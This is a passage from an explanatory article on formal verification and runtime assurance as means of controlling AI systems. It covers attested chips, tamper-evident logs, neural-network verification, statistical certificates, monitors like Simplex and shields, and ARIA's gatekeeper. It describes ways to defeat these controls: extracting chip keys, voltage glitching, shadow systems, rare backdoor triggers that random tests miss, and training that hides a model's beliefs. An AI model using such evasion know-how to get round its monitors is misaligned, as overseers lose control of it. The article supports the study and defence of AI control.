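Verifiers normally receive an existing system and try to describe it accurately, but RAND proposes building one that is simple enough to describe. Operators would have to accept limited connections to the outside, software that doesn't change and strict control over who enters. Keeping the software fixed also means that people don't have to repair the proofs after each update. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that proven technologies are enough to build them today.

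Most data centres will keep their ordinary network software. Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. are trying to verify part of that software in a project that RAND conceived and funded. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the target as about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that perform the handshake for WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections between machines. A successful proof would show that the code follows the protocol and has no memory errors. Because it would cover the deployed code, it would be more useful than a proof about a cleaner rewrite. It would not limit what an authorised program sends through the connection.

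### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

If an intruder gets past these defences, the owner needs a reliable record of what happened. A standard technique is a *hash chain*. Each entry eᵢ in the log comes with a hash hᵢ computed from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The owner regularly copies the latest hash to a separate machine. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and an intruder changes entry 500. This changes h₅₀₀, and normally every hash after it, so the last hash no longer matches the owner's copy.

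To go undetected, the intruder would have to change the log but leave the last hash the same. If we compare the original and altered logs backwards from that hash, we must at some point reach two different inputs for which H gives the same result, because the logs differ. Cryptographers choose H so that nobody can find such a pair in practice. This argument has the same form as the computational proofs for Signal, because it shows that anyone who can alter the log undetected can also break one of its building blocks.

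The proof doesn't cover events that never reached the log. Showing that the log is complete requires proving that the software can't load weights, send data or change a setting without first writing an entry. That is much harder because it requires control over every route, as Moon and Varshney needed for agents. The owner's copy of the latest hash also has to be out of the intruder's reach.

With such logs, auditors wouldn't have to take a company's word for what its systems did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists formal verification among the research that could speed up building trustworthy audit infrastructure. It also calls for using formal verification now, for example to check software that analyses sensitive documents without exposing them.

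### Proving to an outsider what a chip is running

An outsider has no reason to trust a verified limiter or log without evidence that the computer is actually running it. *Hardware-enabled guarantees* are features in or attached to a chip that report on its use, or restrict it, in a way that its owner shouldn't be able to fake. Many depend on *attestation*:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a matching public key.
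2. When the chip starts work, it computes a hash of the software and the model that it has loaded.
3. An inspector sends a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, so the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The inspector checks the signature and looks up the hash in a list of approved software and models.

Governments could use this to check one another's compliance with an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks to international security. The list in step 4 would then contain the models that have passed, and the inspector would learn which model a chip is running without seeing its weights. Formal verification could show that the chip's control software signs only hashes it has computed and runs only models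 on the list.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some of these agreements, but others would first require states to invest heavily in developing and installing new equipment.

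The main difficulty is that the chip's owner may want to cheat. A government can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. It could cut open the package and look for the key, or measure tiny variations in power use that reveal the key bit by bit. It could briefly lower the voltage so that the chip skips the instruction that blocks an unlisted model. It could also put a device between a processor and its memory to read the data passing between them, and researchers have already extracted signing keys from commercial server processors in this way. With the key, the owner can sign any report on an ordinary computer. The proof about the control software is still correct after these attacks, because it applies only if the circuit executes each instruction and does not leak secrets.

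A spy or a dishonest manufacturer could also add a hidden circuit during production, so that the chip no longer matches the verified design. Confidence in these physical protections has to come from inspection and attempts to defeat them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that independent teams try to forge attestations, get around monitoring and set up "shadow systems" that the inspectors don't know about. A shadow system requires no physical attack, because inspectors don't check undeclared chips.

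For these reasons, Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, don't rely on chips alone. Their six layers of verification also include separate monitoring devices and information from people, such as whistleblowers, so a state would have to defeat several different checks.

An inspector can check a chip without trusting it by repeating some of its work. The owner records the inputs and outputs, and the inspector reruns a random sample on a trusted machine. If 1% of the tasks break the rules, a sample of 300 includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the inspector has to know whether a different output comes from cheating or only from adding numbers in a different order, which is the rounding problem that Keystone faces.

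A response to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that repeating a computation exactly is much harder than it sounds. Every component must be deterministic at once, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler, the communication between chips and the data handling, and any update can break this unnoticed. Researchers have demonstrated exact repetition for one model's inference, but doing it permanently for all the work in a large fleet would mean re-engineering the whole stack. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends starting smaller, with a consortium of government and industry that would create hardware testbeds and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

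## Can methods for small neural networks reach language models?

A verified server returns exactly what the model computes, even if that is a lie or instructions for building a weapon. A proof that rules out such answers would have to cover the neural network itself. Researchers can already prove properties of some neural networks, but those networks are far smaller than a language model, and the properties concern quantities such as distances and pixel values.

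### From Reluplex to Marabou

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies an *activation function*. A widely used one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything else in such a network is linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle easily. ReLUs make verification hard because each one gives the solver two cases to consider. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

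*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. The dedicated tools of the time could handle a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex handled larger networks by delaying the split of each ReLU into its two cases. It first looks for numbers that satisfy the linear equations, even if they break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the ReLUs one at a time and splits a ReLU only if the repairs don't work. In practice, it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

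Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the drone and a nearby aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

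These properties are easy to write down because the inputs are physical quantities. For example, "far enough away" is a lower limit on one of the five inputs.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The standard set now has 186 checks, and the annual competition for verification tools allows 116 seconds for each. Katz's group later replaced Reluplex with a tool called Marabou.

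### Passing an interval through two ReLU units

Most of the best tools today use *bound propagation*, which calculates limits on each unit's value, layer by layer. A network with one input x and two ReLU units is enough to show how this works. Its output is

y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x).

Suppose the specification is that y stays between −0.25 and 1.25 whenever x is between −1 and 1. This holds because y = 2x − x = x when x is positive and y = 0 otherwise, so y lies between 0 and 1.

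The simplest kind of bound propagation passes the whole interval through the network:

1. The first unit receives 2x, which lies in [−2, 2]. The second receives x, which lies in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the first unit's output lies in [0, 2] and the second's in [0, 1].
3. The output y is the difference between them. It is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The result guarantees that y lies in [−1, 2] for every input, but this range is too wide to prove the specification. For y to reach 2, the first unit would need x = 1 and the second would need x ≤ 0. The calculation allows this because it keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores the fact that both receive the same x. The byte limiter's analyser raised a false alarm for the same reason.

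Adding layers makes the bound worse. Suppose y becomes the input of an identical network, whose output goes into a third, and so on. The true range remains [0, 1], since each copy leaves numbers in that range unchanged. The guaranteed range doubles in width with each further copy:

| Copies of the network | True range | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−2, 4] |
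| 3 | [0, 1] | [−4, 8] |
| 10 | [0, 1] | [−512, 1,024] |

Better tools bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds still depend on x when the tools combine them. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(2x) is at most x + 1, and ReLU(x) is at least x. Therefore y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1, which proves the upper half of the specification. For the lower half, the best lines of this kind are ReLU(2x) ≥ x/2 and ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, which give y ≥ −0.5, still too weak to prove the specification.

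The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, both units are active and y = x. If x ≤ 0, both are inactive and y = 0. The specification holds in each case, so the proof is complete. This combination of bounding and splitting, called *branch and bound*, can need an exponential number of cases, but good bounds let a tool settle most cases without splitting them further.

### What Marabou found in a Boeing network

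In 2023 Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou to examine a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others, and Cofer (2023) summarises the results in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Marabou confirmed that when another aircraft is flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, the network always turns its own aircraft away from it. But it found that the network does not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

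The second finding is probably more useful, because ordinary tests could easily have missed it. Cofer notes that tests can too easily run 100% of a neural network's code, which is mostly the same arithmetic for every input, and that this measure can't reveal unintended behaviour. Marabou could do so only because somebody had thought to ask about approaching aircraft.

Cofer thought that only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, such as speeds and distances, could realistically be used where safety is most critical. Networks that process images were the hardest to verify, partly because they are large and partly because it's hard to specify what they are required to do. Both problems are worse for language models.

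### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, within which a tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

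The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, so AI now speeds up building verification tools as well as writing proofs.

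The 94% is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because many of the problems are easy. One entrant, SuperSimple, only looks for counterexamples and propagates bounds, without splitting. It still solved 46% of the problems.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property tested on it concerns only small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel. Another set of problems involves checking whether a robot's camera still recognises an object after moving by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such proofs establish a network's stability only for pictures close to the chosen examples.

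Relying on these results also means trusting more software than a proof in Lean requires. Users have to trust the whole tool, because it doesn't have to produce a proof that a small independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. The organisers recorded one answer from α,β-CROWN that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

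Rounding can also make verification results unreliable. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds, so a proof may not hold for inputs that come very close to violating the property.

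### Why scale is a problem

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, and they use several other functions that straight lines fit poorly.

The competition includes a set of problems, designed by the α,β-CROWN team, about transformers that classify images. The team gave the two models only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, so GPT-3 is more than two million times as large. The properties allow each colour value in a picture to change by at most 1/255.

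Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this has a drawback. The competition report gives results for networks that sort small colour pictures into ten categories. A picture is "certified" if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Network | Permitted change per colour value | Correct | Certified | Checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
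|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wider network was slightly more accurate, but the tool certified fewer of its answers and timed out twice as often.

Language adds two further difficulties. First, a proof about a 500-token answer has to account for 500 runs of the model, and the bounds can loosen in every one. Second, prompts don't form intervals. A pixel can become slightly brighter without changing what the picture shows, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and there is no obvious way to cover them with a manageable number of boxes.

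Research on applying these methods to language models has only begun. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. They found that scaling to large, complex models was a persistent problem, and they listed language models as a subject for future work. In 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models. Scale may not remain an obstacle, since the field went from verifying networks with 20 units to verifying networks with millions of parameters in less than a decade.

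### "Do not deceive" has no formula

Even with a solver that could settle any question about any neural network in a second, users would still have to specify the question.

The properties checked for ACAS Xu can be written as a few inequalities, but there is no agreed formal equivalent for "do not deceive". A model can make a false statement without deceiving if it is mistaken or writing fiction, and it can deceive with a true statement that leaves out something important. Whether an answer deceives depends on what the model represents as true and on what the answer leads the reader to believe. A specification would have to define both in terms of the network's numbers and a world model that includes the reader.

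"Do not help with a weapon" and "do not give harmful advice" are both difficult because the harm depends on who uses the answer. Advice on grinding a powder very finely is useful to a pharmacist but dangerous when given to someone planning an attack. Someone could also split a project into a dozen questions whose answers are harmless separately but harmful together.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop with researchers from many universities, says that formal verification scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no analytical form. The participants also found that people use "safety" in many ways that no single concise definition covers.

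One workaround is to have another neural network judge whether an answer is harmful, and to prove that the model never produces an answer the judge rejects. This gives the solver a precise property to check, but the judge, like any measurable stand-in for harm, can be wrong. If it fails to reject harmful answers in a rare language, the model may still produce them even though the proof is valid.

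The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP are closer to language than the rest, and they show how much a precise stand-in for a goal can leave out. One goal is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated variants of such questions with spelling mistakes, different words or different phrasing, and a language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the variants of each question. A tool has to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

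The proof covers every point in the box, but the box only approximates "sentences with the same meaning", so it may exclude a new paraphrase or include a sentence with a different meaning. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The designers suggest that small verified classifiers could filter the inputs of larger systems. This is more realistic than verifying the larger system, provided that nobody treats a proof about the box as a proof about meaning.

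Some properties of text can be specified exactly. For example, we can require that a model never outputs a particular cryptographic key, or that its output is always a valid Cedar policy. But ordinary software can check such properties on the finished text and block anything that fails, so we rarely need a proof about the network. The properties we would most like to prove are ones we can't specify.

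### Certificates from random prompts

One way to avoid the problem of scale is to give up on covering every prompt. A *statistical certificate* gives an upper bound on how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a stated probability distribution. It treats the model as a black box, so the calculation is the same for 10,000 parameters as for a trillion.

Suppose a company draws n random prompts from the distribution and none of the answers fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, p is at most about 3/n, the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A thousand prompts without a failure give a limit of 0.3%. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests recipes, but for a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, it allows up to 300,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the company would need to test about 3 billion prompts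 without a failure.

*Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions. A user writes a short program that assembles random prompts from a graph, such as one of the objects in a traffic scene, and a statistical procedure then certifies a range for the probability that the model's answers are correct. The researchers applied it to Qwen-VL, a model with billions of parameters that accepts images and text. They found that the model gave incorrect and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time when the task was to turn right in the rain. This certificate is useful because it is good evidence that the model is unsafe.

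A certificate has two main weaknesses as evidence that a model is safe. First, it applies only to the stated distribution, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a trillion triggers a backdoor, a test with a billion prompts will almost certainly miss it.

The second is that somebody has to decide which answers count as failures. This is easier than writing a formula, because people can often recognise a deceptive answer even if they can't define deception. But nobody can read 3 billion answers, so a large test again depends on an automatic judge.

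Some VNN-COMP entrants use related methods when a network is too large for their exact ones. NNV and its successor n2v can use *conformal prediction*, which estimates a range for the network's output from random samples. Ladner and colleagues state in their report that the guarantees are only probabilistic. They therefore differ from proofs that cover every input, although both can be called verification.

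### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

A solver normally treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those weights carry out a computation, and researchers who know this may be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

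Researchers trained very small transformers, with one layer and several thousand parameters, to find the largest number in a short list. In the main version, the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. The property to be verified is a lower limit on accuracy, meaning the share of all possible lists that the model answers correctly.

The most direct proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the list and would already be infeasible for lists of 20 numbers.

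The shorter proofs rely on how the model works. Its attention mechanism, which weights each item in the list, gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. So the proof can check how strongly attention favours each number over each smaller one and how reliably the model copies each number, then combine the worst cases. For some of these proofs, the number of steps scales with 64³ (262,144) instead of 64⁴.

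Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, but the guarantees were stronger when the explanation behind the proof matched the model more closely. Proofs could therefore also be used to test an explanation, since a wrong one should lead to a weak guarantee.

The main difficulty they identified resembles the one in the interval example. Even in these tiny models, the weights contain noise that the explanation doesn't account for. The proof has to assume the worst case for each piece of noise, and these worst cases add up even though they may never occur together. A language model has far more unexplained structure, so the bounds could become useless unless researchers can control these errors.

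Compact proofs offer a stronger guarantee than statistical certificates, because the bound on accuracy is a theorem about all possible lists. The bound still allows errors on some lists, and someone who identified those lists could choose them deliberately. The task has an exact right answer, so the experiment didn't have to deal with the missing specification.

Interpretability might eventually help with that as well. If researchers could show that some internal quantity reliably tracks whether a model takes its own statement to be false, a specification could refer to that quantity. They would first have to establish that the quantity remains reliable when training has pressured the model to hide that it takes the statement to be false. A proof that assumes what the quantity means couldn't establish this.

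## Can methods from control engineering bound AI's effects in the physical world?

Control engineers have long worked with controllers that nobody can verify, including human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a simple verified monitor overrides a complex unverified controller before the system can leave a safe region.

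The monitor needs a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot, so the proof about the monitor stays the same if a neural network flies the aircraft instead. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to redo it when they replace the controller. Runtime assurance therefore avoids the problem of scale that makes large networks hard to verify, as long as a monitor can measure the harm.

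### Braking before it is too late

In the standard design, called *Simplex*, a *primary controller* performs well but hasn't been proven safe. A *backup controller* does something simple and safe, such as braking. A monitor predicts whether the primary controller's next command is safe, and a switch passes control to the backup if it isn't.

The monitor must intervene before an accident becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The *safe region* therefore contains only states from which the backup controller can still prevent an accident.

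Suppose a car is approaching a wall. If it travels at speed v and can brake at a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres, so the monitor must act before the distance falls below 10 metres. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the car is now 11.5 metres away:

1. The primary controller's command is to hold the speed at 10 m/s. In a tenth of a second the car would be 10.5 metres away and would still need only 10 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command.
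2. The controller repeats the command. This time the car would end up 9.5 metres away, which is too close, so the monitor switches to the brakes.
3. The car stops half a metre from the wall.

If the controller had tried to accelerate at 3 m/s² in step 1, the monitor would have braked immediately. After accelerating, the car would have been 10.49 metres away and moving at 10.3 m/s, so it would have needed 10.61 metres to stop.

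The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the byte limiter. The car starts in the safe region, and the monitor allows only commands that keep it there. When the monitor rejects a command, the car is still in the region, and full braking keeps it there because each metre the car travels while braking shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller chose its commands, so it holds even if that controller is trying to crash the car.

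The theorem does, however, assume that the car brakes at 5 m/s². If a wet road halves that to 2.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 metres. The monitor still triggers the brakes only when the car is 10.5 metres away, so the car hits the wall at 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h. The theorem is still true for a car that brakes at 5 m/s², but its guarantee doesn't apply to this one.

| Braking the monitor assumes | Actual road | Braking starts at | Result |
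|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Dry | 10.5 m | Stops 0.5 m from the wall |
| 5 m/s² | Wet | 10.5 m | Hits the wall at 6.9 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | Wet | 20.5 m | Stops 0.5 m from the wall |
| 2.5 m/s² | Dry | 20.5 m | Stops 10.5 m from the wall |

The obvious remedy, assuming the worst road the car could meet, makes the car brake much too early on every dry day, and its driver may switch the system off. Because of this danger, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "prevent collisions" below "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

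Auto GCAS also can't use a simple formula for its safe region, because the region depends on the mountains below. It predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The further ahead such a system predicts, the more its errors grow. Auto GCAS also depends on its instruments. If the navigation system failed, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull into the ground, so Auto GCAS checks its supporting systems and doesn't intervene if one has failed.

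### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching abruptly to full braking is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the equipment. A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe it as a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, we can use the distance that would be left over if it braked fully now:

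h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the wall. The controller must then obey the rule

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

which lets the margin h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 5 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

At 10 m/s without braking, the margin shrinks by 10 metres per second. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces this by 2 metres per second. At 15 metres from the wall the margin is 5 metres, so the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. Software makes the smallest change to the primary controller's command that satisfies the rule. If the controller's command is always to brake at 1 m/s², the result at a speed of 10 m/s depends on the distance:

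| Distance to the wall | Margin | Least braking the rule allows | Braking applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a modelling error pushes a system out of the safe region, a controller that obeys the rule will bring it back. This assumes that the controller can apply whatever command the rule requires. For example, when the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and is 8 metres from the wall, the rule requires braking at 6 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s².

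*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) extends control barrier functions to systems whose control limits change over time, and applies them to cruise control. A car could then use a lower braking limit in the rain, but something still has to detect the loss of grip before the car needs the extra stopping distance.

Smooth corrections also take more computation than a switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems that must react in real time with limited resources.

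### Shielding a system while it learns

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. This is risky with real equipment because the software has to make mistakes to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a *shield*, a program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of the specification.

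One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The software has to learn to use as little energy as possible, although nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

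If the valve opens when the tank holds 94 litres, 6 litres could flow in before it is allowed to close again. If no water flowed out, the level would reach 100 litres, which the specification forbids. The shield therefore doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since up to 3 could drain away once it closes.

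Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such rules automatically by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, which may choose any flow within the stated limits. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows any action that is certain to lead to one of these states, so it restricts the learner no more than necessary. The game for the tank has 602 states. It leaves out the heater because energy use does not affect whether the tank overflows.

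A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct unsafe choices afterwards. Correction also works for a system that has finished training and receives no information about the shield. But the learner may never learn to avoid the actions the shield corrects, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

As with the brakes, the guarantee depends on the limits in the model. If the water pressure rises and 3 litres flow in each second, a valve that opens at 93 litres can let in 9 more, and the tank overflows. The algorithm does not guard against this. The controller has to work only in environments that match the model, so the algorithm counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller.

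### A self-driving laboratory

In a *self-driving laboratory*, AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. An AI system can write a command that the equipment accepts but that is dangerous to execute. *Safe-SDL* (2026) presents a design for catching such commands and describes a case from chemical synthesis:

1. The AI planner requested that the robot inject all of the catalyst at once, to finish the reaction quickly.
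2. Before sending anything to the equipment, the software ran the command in a *digital twin*, a simulation that it keeps up to date with sensor readings. The twin predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, which was more than the reactor's cooling could handle.
3. The software rejected the command and prompted the planner to add the catalyst more slowly.
4. The planner proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. The twin predicted a safe temperature throughout, and the reaction went ahead.

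While the robot works, the software compares sensor readings with the prediction and stops the robot if they differ too much. Control barrier functions run on separate hardware as a last check on each command. Pressure vessels also have relief valves that open without any software.

The case illustrates the design well, but its decisive step was a simulation rather than a proof. We can prove that the software refuses any command predicted to raise the temperature above the limit. The accuracy of that prediction depends on measurements of how much heat the reaction releases and how quickly the reactor loses it. Safe-SDL recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions until experiments provide these measurements. It also acknowledges that usually only a small fraction of such a system's code is formally verified.

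An AI system running a laboratory can also misidentify what is in the flask. Safe-SDL describes another incident in which a reaction produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product, so the measuring instrument couldn't distinguish them. The AI system carried on and ended up with a useless mixture. Nobody was in immediate danger, but any safety check on the later steps would have been based on the wrong chemicals. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

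### ARIA's gatekeeper

In 2024 the British research funding agency ARIA published a plan to extend these ideas to advanced AI. Its programme director at the time, David Dalrymple, was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, which would work out the real-world consequences of an AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Building one would require advanced AI models to do three jobs:

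- Some models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a safety specification. For example, the specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
- Others would search for proofs that the agent stays within the limit. A small, formally verified program would check the proofs.
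- A training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

The finished system could also check its decisions while running, as in Simplex. If it couldn't verify the main controller's proposed action, it would switch to a backup with stronger guarantees but lower performance. Another monitor would check whether incoming data still fit the world model, much as a sensor might detect a wet road.

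| System | World model | What happens when a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A formula for the stopping distance | The car brakes |
| Water tank | Limits on the flow in and out | The shield chooses a safe valve position |
| Self-driving laboratory | A simulation based on known chemistry | The software rejects the command |
| ARIA's gatekeeper | A model that AI systems help to write and people audit | A backup controller takes over |

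In the last row, both the model and the backup are much harder to get right. An engineer can check the stopping-distance formula in minutes, but a team might need months to audit a model of a national electricity grid. Hobbs and colleagues note that, as a backup, a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. A grid has no comparable safe state, because switching it off is itself a disaster, so its backup has to keep supply and demand balanced.

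ARIA proposed starting with narrow applications. Its main examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating capacity in 5G networks. A longer list included medical devices, robots that work around people, aircraft, infectious diseases, and climate and weather prediction.

In its criteria for choosing among them, ARIA anticipates some of the objections below. Scientists should already broadly understand the problem and be able to measure it well enough. Small differences in the starting conditions shouldn't make the predictions unreliable. There should also be an existing controller or predictor for comparison, which in some cases could serve as the backup. Grids and telephone networks seem to fit these criteria fairly well, but weather fits them poorly because it is so sensitive to starting conditions.

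ARIA's long-term aim was to show that AI with quantitative guarantees could, within 15 years, help defend humanity against rogue AI systems. It has since moved its focus towards verification tools and cybersecurity.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of two plans for strong physical guarantees: the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues that underlies the gatekeeper, and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software but argues that it can't deliver strong guarantees against the main threats from AI in the near term.

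One reason is that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to derive a proof. Suppose we want to prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful. According to Dickson, the only precise way to find out what a new virus does to people would be to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to model, because its effects depend on who reads a message and what they do with it.

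Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain. It took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand.

Dickson's other main argument is that strong physical guarantees have almost no precedents. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They showed that certain internal bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be extremely valuable, so Dickson would expect somebody to have produced one if it were practical.

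### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. He argued mainly that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, instead of having to verify existing ones. Chip designers already do something similar when they follow design rules that keep a circuit's behaviour predictable despite the complicated underlying physics.

On this view, a DNA synthesis machine can be made safer without simulating a human body. A biosafety board could list permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. The specification then covers only whether a sequence is on the list, which ordinary software can check. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the board could approve a sequence whose danger nobody has recognised, and other machines might lack this check.

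Omohundro's priority is secure infrastructure, meaning software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attacks, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. If AI ran on such hardware, people could firmly limit an AI system's computing power and its ability to copy itself. A powerful AI could still propose designs and actions, but each would be accepted only if the AI supplied a proof that passed a simple checker.

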